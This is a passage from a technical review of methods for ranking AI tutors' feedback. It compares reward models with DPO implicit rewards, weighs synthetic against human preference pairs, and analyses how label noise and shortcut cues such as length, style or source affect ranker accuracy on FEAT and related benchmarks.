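| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| Programming (RewardBench) | 0.754 | 0.830 |

The reward model is more accurate in the first four rows, where the subject matter stays the same. But paraphrasing lowers the two rankers' accuracy by almost the same amount, 0.065 and 0.067, and translation lowers the reward model's accuracy more. Most of the gap between the rankers is already present on the held-out pairs. Razin and colleagues argue that even those pairs resemble a change of wording, because new answers on familiar kinds of topic use different words. That is plausible, but if so, the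 paraphrased rows support their account less strongly than the small experiment suggests.

The evidence was clearer for models trained on mathematics. Reward models and implicit rewards both reached 97% accuracy on held-out pairs from RewardMATH. On RewardBench's mathematics problems, the reward models reached 98.8%, but the implicit rewards reached only 51.5%, barely above chance.

When the subject shifted from general requests to math and programming, implicit rewards did as well as reward models or better, with an average accuracy of 0.720 against 0.621. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this to future work. The advantage may not be dependable, since Lin and colleagues found the opposite with a different model trained on UltraFeedback. On RewardBench's reasoning tasks, their reward model scored 83% and their implicit reward scored 72%.

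The two studies' results also differ on familiar data. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Lin and colleagues found a gap of at most 2.7 points, while Razin and colleagues found one of 10.6 points. The amount of training data may explain the difference, because Lin and colleagues used about 100,000 examples and Razin and colleagues used 2,000. A larger dataset covers more ways of wording a good answer, which should help a ranker that depends on exact words. FEAT's training set falls between the two, with roughly 50,000 pairs.

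### Does ranking well require writing well?

A DPO-trained model may also rank worse than a reward model because judging is often easier than writing. A reward model only has to recognise a good text. DPO raises the implicit reward of a text by making the model more likely to write it, so one might expect a DPO-trained model to rank well only if it also learns to write well.

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to rank responses correctly without becoming likely to generate correct ones. Its implicit reward can put every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of generating a correct response grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, that factor is about 55. A model that initially wrote a correct response once in a billion attempts could therefore rank every correct response above every incorrect one and still write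 a correct response at most about 55 times in a billion.

The researchers tested the argument on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with a valid route as the chosen response and an invalid one as the rejected response. On 200 new networks, the reward model's accuracy was 0.980 and the implicit reward's was 0.993. The DPO-trained model produced no valid routes when given one attempt per network.

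Razin and colleagues tested two further explanations, and neither accounted for the gap. One was that an implicit reward uses the representations before every token, whereas a reward model usually uses only the last one. The other was that an implicit reward involves a reference model. They trained a reward model on the average of all the representations and an implicit reward without a reference model, but much the same gap remained. If that result carries over to FEAT, leaving out the reference model wouldn't by itself explain DPO's low scores there, at least if Seo and colleagues had also left it out during training.

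A third kind of ranker gives a model the response, asks whether it is good, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Like an implicit reward, this score is based on token probability, but the ranker ordered the paraphrases in the small experiment perfectly and scored 0.667 on the paraphrased UltraFeedback answers, close to the reward model's 0.687. The DPO-trained model's weakness therefore seems to come from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own words, not from using token probabilities in general.

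### What this predicts for feedback

None of these experiments used feedback for students, so applying their results to tutoring is an inference. Good feedback can be worded in many ways that share few words. In the library example, "Which sentence mentions Friday?" and "Look again at what the passage tells you about the end of the week" give almost the same hint. A reward model that has learned to score one highly should also score the other highly if the base model represents them similarly. DPO's implicit reward may not, because its score for the other hint depends on how training changed the probabilities of those particular words in similar contexts.

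The same mechanism could sometimes favour DPO. "On Friday it closes at five" and "On Friday it closes at six" differ by one word, but only one is correct. If the base model represents them almost identically, a reward model will have trouble scoring them differently. DPO's implicit reward scores the differing word directly, but the DPO model still has to learn from the passage which time is right, so it is uncertain whether this would help in practice.

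FEAT may understate DPO's disadvantage because the same five sources wrote the training and test replies, and a ranker that relies on wording can benefit from habits of phrasing that recur in both. DPO's disadvantage would probably grow if a school replaced one of the sources with a newer model, or if teachers edited the replies into their own style.

### Training on whole rankings

Ordinary DPO learns from pairs, but it can also learn from a complete ranking through the Plackett-Luce model's series of choices. Let r₁ to r₅ be the implicit rewards of five candidates, numbered from best to worst. The loss is

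−Σᵢ₌₁⁴ log[exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + … + exp(r₅))]

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that the term β log Z(x) cancels at every choice, and that with two candidates the loss equals the ordinary DPO loss. Before training, all the implicit rewards are zero, so all 120 orders of five candidates are equally likely and the loss starts at log 120, or about 4.79.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) compared the two methods in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. For each prompt, they collected five responses from language models of different strengths and used a reward model to set the reference order. They kept only prompts where neighbouring responses had clearly different scores, which left 1,675 for training and 369 for testing. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with the reference order.

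| Model | Before training | DPO on pairs | DPO on rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.113 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.043 | 0.042 | 0.047 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.439 | 0.448 | 0.453 |

Training on whole rankings raised the correlation for all three models, but only by 0.005 to 0.014. For the 1.5B model, the gain was no larger than the variation between training runs. Haldar and colleagues attribute the improvement to structure that is lost when a ranking is split into pairs. But the ten pairs together still determine the complete order, so the two losses use the same information and differ in how they weight the comparisons.

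Haldar and colleagues ranked responses by their average log-probability per token, without the reference model, so these correlations don't measure implicit rewards. This may be why the 7B model already reached 0.439 before any preference training and gained so little from it, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the reference model largely determines the raw ranking. Haldar and colleagues also prove that, with perfect training on their own objectives, the implicit reward never reverses the true order, but raw probability is guaranteed to follow that order only if β is small enough to overcome the reference model's initial preferences.

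Their own objectives also use whole rankings, but give more weight to comparisons between responses that are far apart in the order. The best of them raised the correlation to 0.165, 0.154 and 0.486 for the three models. Changing the ranking loss therefore made more difference than switching DPO from pairs to rankings.

FEAT's five-reply rankings would suit this kind of training, which might raise DPO's score somewhat. But the implicit reward would still come from the probabilities of a reply's own words, so if Razin and colleagues are right about the cause, it would still depend on wording.

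### When one model writes and ranks

DPO makes most sense when a developer is already using it to train the model that writes the feedback. The developer can then rank with the implicit reward instead of training a second model, although ranking still requires the reference model. Such a ranker may make many errors, however. *AgenticGen* (2026), a system that plans and drafts video advertisements, used DPO on preference pairs labeled according to the advertisements' business performance. Training raised the share of pairs that the model ordered correctly from 50.2%, about chance, to 57.4%.

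A separate reward model can still be worth using. Lin and colleagues had a DPO-trained model write eight answers to each prompt, used a ranker to pick the best and worst, and trained the model again on those pairs. Before this extra training, judges preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's in 10.1% of comparisons. After two rounds, they did so in 11.1% when the ranker was the model's own implicit reward and 13.9% when it was a separate reward model.

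*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) explains that implicit rewards can also score individual tokens or steps, even after training only on labels for whole responses, because a text's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. In tutoring, these scores might help find the sentence that spoils an otherwise good comment. However, they are less certain than scores for the whole comment, because the parts aren't labeled separately in training.

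A developer who wants one model to both write and rank feedback has to decide when to stop DPO training. Chen and colleagues found that writing quality and the accuracy of ranking by raw probability improved together early in training. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the writing got worse. The version that ranks best may therefore write worse feedback than an earlier one, so the developer should test both abilities at each stage. If the system only needs to rank replies from other sources, a scalar reward model is the better default.

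## Can synthetic preferences replace human rankings in training?

A ranker trained on synthetic preferences can order feedback much better than chance. In FEAT, rankers trained only on synthetic pairs beat chance by about two thirds as much as those trained on human rankings. Adding a small share of human rankings closed the gap for some base models but not for others. Much depends on how researchers make the pairs, because a ranker can learn any regular difference between chosen and rejected texts, even one unrelated to quality.

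### Making pairs without judging each one

The method that takes the least work picks the preferred text by how each text was produced. For DIRECT-Generated, the synthetic part of FEAT, Seo and colleagues took 1,480 questions from MCTest, a reading test built on short children's stories, and picked a wrong option at random as the student's answer. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 70B then wrote feedback from two prompts, one with no criteria and one with five (be correct, withhold the answer, guide the student, diagnose the error and encourage). Feedback written with the criteria is always the chosen text, and nobody checked whether it was better. The dataset has 4,440 pairs, which is consistent with one pair per question from each model. *Just Say What You Want* (2024) applies a similar rule to general requests, prompting a model for an answer that deserves ten out of ten and for one that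 deserves less.

Researchers can also score each text against a rubric and pair texts with different scores. Scarlatos and colleagues did this with GPT-4, whose yes-or-no answers on 80 comments matched human answers 76% of the time on average. Mistakes about correctness distort the scores most, because an incorrect comment should score zero but can score near the top of the scale if GPT-4 accepts it as correct. About one in five of the comments that GPT-4 accepted as correct were incorrect according to the human annotators.

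Scarlatos and colleagues also built pairs that don't depend on GPT-4's judgement, by matching a comment with one written for a different wrong answer. They used both kinds of pairs to train a model that writes feedback. After ordinary fine-tuning on teachers' comments, 65% of the model's comments were correct. DPO on the scored pairs raised this to 70%, and adding the mismatched pairs raised it to 77%. GPT-4 both labelled the scored pairs and graded the model's comments, so part of the first gain may only reflect GPT-4's own habits, though the second gain is harder to explain that way.

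A third way to label pairs is by the skill of the writer. In the Bridge dataset, expert teachers rewrote novices' replies from real online mathematics tutoring, and the expert's version counts as the better one. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, used 482 such pairs to test a reward model, but trained it on other data. Some of their training pairs came from MRBench, a set of tutor replies that annotators had marked on eight criteria, and the reply that met more criteria was treated as the better one. Others came from MathDial, which is annotated with what the teacher was trying to do in each reply. They also built pairs automatically from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and ranked guiding questions above pieces of the solution.

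| Training pairs | Number | Expert's reply ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Built automatically from GSM8K | 22,000 | 60% |
| MathDial, from annotated teaching moves | 3,600 | 77% |
| MRBench, from annotated criteria | 4,500 | 80% |
| MRBench and MathDial | 8,100 | 84% |

The labels are synthetic in the sense that nobody compared the two replies in most of these pairs. But the last three rows are based on human annotations of individual replies, and MRBench produced a far better ranker than GSM8K with a fifth as many pairs.

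Finally, a model can edit an existing text to make it better or worse. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), a weaker model writes the rejected text, and a stronger model improves it slightly to produce the chosen text. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) describes a looser version, in which a model reads a good answer and guidelines, then writes a bad answer.

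### How well FEAT's synthetic pairs transfer

Seo and colleagues trained all their rankers on the synthetic pairs and tested them on the human rankings. The table shows results averaged over the five base models. The last column shows how far each score is from 0.60, the overlap expected by chance.

| Ranker | Trained on human rankings | Trained on synthetic pairs | Share of the lead over chance kept |
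|---|---|---|---|
| Pair classifier | 0.791 | 0.726 | 66% |
| Reward model | 0.802 | 0.723 | 61% |
| RankNet | 0.778 | 0.730 | 73% |
| DPO | 0.765 | 0.702 | 62% |
| Vote of the four | 0.799 | 0.739 | 70% |

Individual results ranged from 0.69 to 0.76. Seo and colleagues call the rankings "highly comparable" to human ones, which overstates the similarity, given the last column.

The results also became less predictable. The pair classifier had both the highest score (0.761, on Llama 1B) and the lowest (0.687, on the instruction-tuned version of the same model). The reward model's standard deviation over five seeds was at most 0.007 when trained on human rankings, but between 0.027 and 0.048 when trained on synthetic pairs. Different training runs apparently fit the synthetic labels in different ways, some of which carried over to human rankings better than others. A developer can't tell which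 runs carried over well without some human rankings to test on.

The two kinds of training differ in several ways, so the drop doesn't measure label quality alone. The synthetic pairs are about different passages, written for children in grades one to four, and include nothing like the replies from the small GPT-2 systems in the human-ranked data. The content of the pairs may matter most. Seo and colleagues observe that feedback written without the criteria often states the right answer, and in their published examples all three such comments are accurate but give the answer away. Pairs like these teach a ranker to penalise revealing the answer, but much less about spotting false statements, even though the human annotators put correctness first.

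To test the choice of criteria, Seo and colleagues generated a second synthetic dataset using only the two criteria the annotators had used, correctness and withholding the answer. Rankers trained on it usually did worse than those trained on the original five-criteria dataset. On Llama 1B, every ranker did better with five criteria, and DPO improved the most, by 11.41%. Since DPO scored 0.693 with five criteria, it must have been close to chance with two. On Qwen, every ranker except the pair classifier did better with five, while the results for the other models were mixed.

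Seo and colleagues suggest that richer feedback helps rankers generalise. Another possibility is that using only two criteria barely changed what the models wrote. A strong model that has the right answer will usually be accurate without being asked, which leaves only one criterion to separate the texts. Asking for hints, diagnosis and encouragement makes the chosen text more distinctive, and those qualities may be more common in replies that annotators ranked highly for other reasons.

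### Adding some human rankings

Seo and colleagues then added between 5% and 100% of the human training data to the synthetic pairs. With Llama 3B IT, the pair classifier, DPO and the majority vote needed 5% of the human data to beat the same rankers trained on all of the human data alone, and the reward model and RankNet needed between 5% and 10%. With the base version of Llama 3B, the rankers needed at most 10% to 25%, depending on the ranker. With Qwen, they mostly needed more than half, and some needed more than three quarters. The paper's main claim that 5–10% is enough therefore holds for only some of the models tested.

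The mixtures succeed with Llama 3B IT partly because the baseline is low. Its pair classifier averaged only 0.773 when trained on human rankings, perhaps because of a failed run, while Qwen's averaged 0.806. The low baseline doesn't fully explain the success, however, because the reward model's baseline was 0.802 for both Llama and Qwen.

Even a 5% share of the human training set may also supply many pairs. Seo and colleagues don't state whether the set's 5,025 entries are items or pairs. Items seem more likely, in which case 5% is about 250 items and yields about 2,500 pairs. At 10%, the human rankings would supply about 5,000 pairs and, combined with the 3,996 synthetic pairs used for training, make up more than half of the mixture. Ranking 500 items would still take far less work than ranking 5,000.

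The results don't include a ranker trained on the small human share alone. If 250 ranked items were enough to reach 0.80, the synthetic pairs would add nothing. That is plausible if the reference order, rather than the amount of training data, limits the scores.

Experiments on other tasks suggest that synthetic data can replace most human data, but that a remaining small amount of human data is valuable. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) replaced increasing shares of the human examples in eight fact-checking and question-answering datasets with synthetic ones. Replacing up to 90% made little difference to performance, but replacing the last 10% caused a severe decline. Adding as few as 125 human examples improved models trained only on synthetic data, and achieving the same gain with synthetic data took about ten times as many examples. Unlike ranking feedback,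 these tasks have right answers, so the exact proportions may not carry over.

### What a ranker can learn instead of quality

In FEAT's published examples, all three chosen comments begin with "Consider", as in "Consider re-reading the part of the story", and none of the three rejected comments do. Six comments are too few to prove much about the whole dataset, but they illustrate the danger of basing preference labels on prompts. If the criteria reliably produce a certain phrase, a ranker can label the training pairs correctly by recognising that phrase.

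Suppose a ranker's score is a × quality + b × style, and in every training pair the chosen text is one unit ahead on both. The score difference is then a + b, so the loss is −log σ(a + b). A ranker that has learned only quality (a = 3, b = 0) and one that has learned only style (a = 0, b = 3) both have a loss of 0.05, and more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. A human-ranked pair in which the better reply has the plainer style would, because only the first ranker orders it correctly.

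Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) make this argument more generally in *RRM*. If 80% of chosen answers are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by counting words. In their training data, the chosen answer was longer in about 60% of pairs. They also planted the opening "Sure, here is the response:" in a tenth of the chosen answers. A ranker trained on the altered pairs favoured answers with that opening when choosing the best of 8 or 64.

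Their remedy, like the mismatched comments in mathematics feedback, pairs each answer with answers to other requests. The answer that fits the request is labeled as preferred, and if neither fits, the pair is labeled a tie. A cue such as length or a stock opening then appears about equally often in preferred and rejected answers. This raised a ranker's accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, a general test for reward models. The answers the ranker chose as the best of 64 also became shorter, averaging 1,770 characters instead of 2,992. But accuracy on reasoning tasks fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Seo and colleagues also added feedback from other contexts during training, which may have weakened some of the cues in their prompts. Adding this feedback can't remove a cue that marks the better of two comments on the same answer, because the ranker still trains on the original pairs, where that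 cue predicts the preferred comment.

A ranker can be strongly biased toward a trait that its training labels favor only slightly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models trained on a widely used collection of preference pairs. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, it was the preferred answer just 54% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to add jargon, vagueness, flattery, length or list formatting, keeping the rest as similar as possible. On pairs that differed in jargon, and on those that differed in vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. In FEAT's synthetic data, any trait that the five criteria always produce would predict the label 100% of the time. Vagueness is especially worrying in tutoring because a vague comment is an easy way to avoid revealing the answer.

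Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the biases by adding pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain the unwanted trait. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It rose by about four points for flattery and five for lists, because the models had not originally overvalued either trait and the new pairs made them undervalue both.

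Minimal edits address the problem more directly. In the example with a and b, a pair that differs in quality but not in style has a loss of −log σ(a). This loss is 0.05 for the ranker that learned quality and 0.69 for the one that learned style, so training now favours the first. Such pairs are hard to produce because an edit to one quality can accidentally change others. Srivastava and colleagues added their tie-labelled pairs partly for this reason. *DynaCF* (2026) describes making edits with fixed rules instead of letting a language model rewrite freely, with checks that discard any text that has changed too much.

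Edits can introduce a stylistic cue. If a strong model always improves a weaker model's text, the chosen text always has the strong model's style. Including edits that worsen the text helps, because the edited text is then sometimes the rejected one.

### Minimal edits tested on human preferences

In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) tested this approach on tutors' replies to math mistakes. They gave each reply in MRBench a weighted score. Locating the mistake, providing guidance and being coherent each counted for 1 point, and an encouraging tone for only 0.05.

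Four annotators with master's degrees in computer science or language processing then compared replies in pairs. On the 86 pairs that all four judged, Fleiss' kappa was 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed perfectly on the 22 pairs whose weighted scores differed by more than 0.5, and they sided with the weighted score 88% of the time. On the 64 closer pairs, kappa fell to 0.62.

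Some disagreements with the weighted score were about teaching style. In one example, a student had calculated 6 × 9 + 2 as 99. One tutor's reply explained that multiplication comes before addition, and it earned the maximum score of 4.55. Another asked, "What was your first step?" and scored 3.30 because it didn't locate the mistake. The annotators preferred the question. From such discussions they drew up an order of priorities: factual accuracy, identifying the mistake, guiding the student step by step, addressing the core misconception, withholding the final answer, and clarity. Withholding the answer is fifth on this list, but FEAT's annotators put it second, so a ranker trained to suit one group might not suit the other.

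Petukhova and Kochmar first used language models to label the pairs. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human choice on 58% to 66% of 337 pairs, depending on the model and prompt, and combining the three raised agreement only to 67%. The models could also label two replies as tied, which may have lowered their accuracy. In *AITutor-EvalKit*, Naeem, Maurya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 mark single replies on four criteria with "yes", "to some extent" or "no". GPT-5 matched human annotators 66% of the time, while a small model trained on human annotations matched them 72% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need human labels to check.

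Claude Sonnet 4 was still useful as an editor. Petukhova and Kochmar had it improve flawed replies in one respect at a time, such as locating the mistake or addressing the misconception, and then in all respects at once. They also had it damage good replies, for instance by revealing the answer or stating something false. They labeled each improved reply as better than its original, and each original as better than its damaged version. Two annotators who checked samples agreed with the labels in 97% and 92% of cases.

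This produced 11,346 training pairs. Roughly 7,000 of them compare an original reply with a version that edits one or all of its teaching qualities, and the edited version is better in about 59% of these. A ranker that learned only to recognise Claude's editing would therefore do little better than chance on these pairs.

The table shows how often reward models trained on different pairs matched the human choice. The test set had 414 pairs, including some the researchers inferred by counting A as better than C when annotators preferred A to B and B to C.

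| Training pairs | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted scores | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Minimal edits | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Weighted scores and edits that better address the misconception | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Weighted scores and edits that better identify the mistake | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The edits alone worked as well as the weighted scores, which depend on human annotation of every reply. They worked no better, even though the edited pairs were almost always labeled correctly and there were nearly four times as many. One reason may be that each edit changes a reply in a single direction. A ranker can learn from such pairs that locating the mistake and guiding the student are both good, but not which matters more when two replies each do one of them. It often has to make that choice when comparing real replies, and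 also when training on the pairs with weighted scores.

The smallest model's errors fit this explanation. The versions trained on weighted scores and on edits shared only about 30% of their mistakes. If that means each version repeats 30% of the other's mistakes, the overlap is about what we would expect if their errors were unrelated, since each is wrong on about 31% of pairs. Two rankers usually overlap more than that because the same pairs are hard for both. On that reading, at least one of the two versions would be right on about 90% of pairs, yet training on all the data together gave an accuracy of only 0.69.

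The best result, 0.74, should be treated with some caution. Petukhova and Kochmar tried 14 mixtures of weighted scores with one group of edits, and accuracy on the human test ranged from 0.67 to 0.74. They don't report using separate data to choose the best mixture. The two best mixtures beat training on weighted scores alone with p-values of 0.018 and 0.047, but a strict correction for 14 attempts would require a p-value below about 0.004. The gain also nearly disappeared on the two larger models. With 414 pairs, the margin of error is at least four percentage points, and more if the ranker tends to get pairs from the same dialogue right or wrong together.

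Even 0.68 or 0.69 is a good result for such a small model. Skywork-Reward-V2, with eight billion parameters, reached 0.64 on the same test. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the model was trained on 26 million curated pairs, labelled by people and language models together, and that it led all open reward models on seven general benchmarks. RewardAnything, another general model of the same size, reached 0.68 when its prompt described what makes a good tutor's reply. The reward model by Macina and colleagues reached 0.69, though training on some of the same replies may have given it an advantage.

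Petukhova and Kochmar also compared their best model with that of Macina and colleagues on 181 expert-novice pairs from Bridge, and both scored 0.83. The novices' replies are often generic, such as "try again", so a ranker can identify the expert's reply without being able to choose between two reasonable hints. The human test set is harder by design, because the annotators mostly judged pairs with similar scores. A tutoring system that generates all its candidates with strong models will have to make choices more like those in the human test.

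### What best-of-N pairs teach

Developers often make preference pairs by generating N candidates and pairing the best, as the chosen text, with either the worst or a random other candidate. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from such pairs, assuming that the best candidate is always identified correctly.

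Let F(y) be the share of the generator's possible texts that are worse than y. For y to be the best of N candidates, the other N − 1 must all be worse, which has probability F(y)ᴺ⁻¹. If the rejected text is an independent random draw, the ideal reward is the logarithm of how often a text is chosen relative to how often it is rejected. When no single text is very likely, this gives approximately

r(y) = (N − 1) log F(y) + constant

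The reward puts texts in the right order, but it measures their standing in the pool rather than their usefulness. With N = 5, a comment that beats 90% of the pool scores 2.35 above one that beats 50%. If a weaker model generated the pool, the same two comments might beat 99% and 90% of it, and the gap would shrink to 0.38. Pukdee and colleagues show that the reward gap between two texts grows with the share of the pool that falls between them. In practice the rejected text comes from the same N candidates, so the formula isn't exact, but the error shrinks as N grows.

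A larger N widens the gaps between paired texts, which makes the order easier to learn from few pairs. But with a very large N, nearly every pair contains an excellent text and an ordinary or terrible one, so the ranker learns little about the texts in between. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher with N = 2 than with N = 8. With real answers to general requests, a larger N helped when pairs were scarce, but not when they were plentiful. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, though the N = 2 setup needed only half as many generated answers. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are expensive and a small one when they are cheap.

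FEAT's human rankings avoid this narrowing because training uses all ten pairs from each item, including close ones. Keeping only the best and worst of the five comments would discard the comparisons between neighbours, which a tutoring system needs when all its drafts are decent. The pool should also contain near misses, such as a fluent hint that misdiagnoses the error, so that the ranker has examples between the good and the obviously bad.

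Synthetic labels make this harder, because the analysis assumes perfect labels and close pairs are the ones most often mislabelled. If human judgement is limited, it makes sense to use it on the close pairs and leave the obvious ones to a rule or a model.

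## Does agreement with the reference order show that a ranker picks better feedback?

In experiments on general requests, rankers that agree more closely with a reference tend to select better answers, though the relationship is loose. Seo and colleagues measured only agreement for FEAT, so their results don't show whether a student would be better off with the reply a ranker puts first.

### Ties in the annotators' order

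If FEAT's two criteria are yes-or-no questions, they allow only four grades, so at least two of the five replies must share one. As in the library example, something other than the criteria must then have decided at least one of the ten pairs. The criteria leave three pairs undecided if three replies share a grade, and six pairs if four do.

One of the published examples seems to contain a larger tie. The student has apparently given one of two reasons from a passage. GPT-3.5's reply confirms the answer and asks for the other reason, while the human reply says that the answer is half right and one reason is missing. Both look correct and neither reveals the missing reason, yet the annotators ranked GPT-3.5's reply first and the human's third, with a reply from one of the GPT-2 systems between them. Either the GPT-2 reply has the same grade as the other two, which makes a three-way tie, or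 the annotators didn't follow the rule.

The annotators may have judged how fully each reply met the criteria, not just whether it met them. Seo and colleagues define a correct reply as one that gives specific and accurate information, and one correct reply can be more specific than another. Judging by degree would remove the forced ties, but the order would then depend on how much detail each annotator wanted.

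If annotators broke ties by a consistent preference, such as for a friendlier tone, a ranker can raise its score by learning that preference. If they broke ties arbitrarily, a ranker can't predict their choices and loses points on them, even though those choices make no difference to the student under the stated criteria.

### How labelling errors change the score

Annotators also make mistakes. Suppose they order a share q of all pairs correctly, and a ranker orders a share a correctly. A pair has only two possible orders, so the ranker agrees with the annotators when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent,

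measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

If the reference order is right on 85% of pairs (q = 0.85), a perfect ranker agrees with it on 85% of pairs, because it disagrees with every wrong label. A ranker that is right on 80% of pairs has an agreement rate of 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71.

| True accuracy of the ranker | Labels 100% right | Labels 85% right | Labels 70% right |
|---|---|---|---|
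| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If each reference label is correct with probability q, labelling errors multiply a ranker's lead over chance by 2q − 1, which is 0.7 when q is 0.85. A 20-point gap in accuracy between two rankers then shrinks to 14 points, and a test needs about twice as many items to detect it. A tester who knows q can reverse the calculation to recover the true accuracy.

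In practice, mistakes are rarely independent, because close pairs are hard for both the annotators and the ranker. Suppose both always get the easy half of the pairs right, while on the other half the annotators are right 70% of the time and the ranker 60%. Their overall accuracies are still 0.85 and 0.80, but the ranker's measured accuracy rises from 0.71 to 0.77.

Shared biases can push it much higher. If e is the share of pairs that the annotators and the ranker both get wrong, then

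measured accuracy = a + q − 1 + 2e

For the same two accuracies, e is 0.03 when the ranker's mistakes are independent of the annotators' mistakes. If the ranker repeats every one of the annotators' mistakes, e is 0.15 and its measured accuracy is 0.95. A perfect ranker's measured accuracy is still 0.85, so it would score ten points lower than a ranker that is wrong on a fifth of all pairs.

A ranker trained on the annotators' rankings will probably share some of their biases. If they tend to prefer longer comments whether or not the extra length helps, the ranker will learn the same preference and score higher on the test for it. In FEAT, the training and test rankings come from the same annotation project, so the test can't expose such a bias. Sun and colleagues simulated random label noise, which is less harmful than systematic bias.

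### Measuring the ceiling

A tester can estimate label accuracy by having two people rank the same replies separately. If each orders 85% of pairs correctly and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs. A perfect ranker would agree with either of them on 85%, so a ranker can agree with an annotator more often than the annotators agree with each other. In Kendall's tau, the limit is the square root of the tau between the annotators. If that tau is 0.49, a ranker whose errors are independent of theirs can reach at most 0.70.

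Combining several people's judgements raises the ceiling. A majority of three such annotators would be right on 94% of pairs.

In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) estimated a ceiling of this kind for rankings of language models. Their tool finds existing test questions that suit a particular use. They ranked eight models on the questions it found and compared the result with the models' ranking on an established test of the same skill. A small set of questions gives a noisy ranking, so tau could be low for that reason alone. They therefore drew 50 random subsets of the established test, each about as large as the retrieved set, and measured how well the ranking on each subset agreed with the ranking on the whole test. The average is the highest tau one could expect from a set that small.

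For some uses, the retrieved questions fell far short of this ceiling and even reversed the ranking, although people had judged them relevant. Diddee and colleagues attribute the reversals partly to differences in question format and scoring.

For feedback, a tester could draw subsets of annotators instead of subsets of questions. Comparing two separate groups would be safer than comparing a subset with all the annotators, because the subset's judgements would count on both sides and inflate the agreement. Neither method removes biases that all the annotators share, so the result is an upper limit on how closely a ranker can match these annotators, not on how well it can judge feedback.

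Without a figure for agreement between FEAT's annotators, we can't tell how close an average overlap of 0.80 is to the highest overlap a ranker could be expected to reach. Figures from other projects are a poor substitute, because agreement depends on how many close pairs a dataset contains. Petukhova and Kochmar's annotators, for example, agreed perfectly on clear-cut pairs of tutoring replies but much less on close ones.

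### Recognising the source of a reply

Every item in DIRECT-Manual has replies from the same five sources, and some of the sources are easy to recognise. In the two items that Seo and colleagues print in full, both GPT-2 systems write entirely in lower case, while the other three sources use capitals. Replies from the two GPT-2 systems average 9 and 29 words, compared with 10 for humans, 18 for GPT-3.5 and 21 for GPT-4. Capitalisation and word count would probably be enough to identify the source of most replies, but not to distinguish GPT-3.5 from GPT-4.

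If some sources usually beat others, a ranker could score well by learning which source tends to win, without judging whether a reply suits the student's mistake. Nobody has shown that FEAT's rankers do this.

The published predictions would fit a ranker that orders replies by which model wrote them. In both printed examples, the ranker put GPT-4 first and GPT-3.5 second. The annotators did the same in one example but put GPT-4 fourth in the other. Two examples can't establish a pattern, and the second may contain a misprint. GPT-4 may also write the best reply most of the time, in which case a ranker with good judgement would often put it first.

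A baseline that ignores the text would help separate these explanations. It would order the sources by their average place in the training rankings and use that order for every test item. Seo and colleagues report no such baseline. Suppose half the annotators' orders matched one fixed sequence of sources and the other half were random. The fixed sequence would then have an average overlap of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80, the same score as FEAT's reward models. If the real baseline scored that high, the rankers' results would be no evidence that they can judge individual replies. If it scored 0.65, the rankers must have learned a good deal more than the usual order of the sources.

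The rankers trained only on synthetic pairs provide some indirect evidence. Their training data contained no replies from FEAT's five sources, so they can't have learned from the annotators how those sources usually rank, yet they ordered the replies better than chance. Part of what they learned therefore carries over to new writers. That part could still be a preference for style, since GPT-4's replies resemble the polished text marked as better in the synthetic pairs. The further gain from training on human rankings could come from learning the annotators' priorities, from recognising the sources or from both.

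A more direct test would hold out each of the five sources in turn, training a ranker on replies from the other four and testing it on items that include the held-out source. A ranker that relied on recognizing sources would not have learned where to rank the new one, so its accuracy should drop on pairs that include it. Some drop would be expected even without recognition, because a new source also makes new kinds of mistakes. Converting all the replies to lower case before testing would be a simple check on the most obvious cue.

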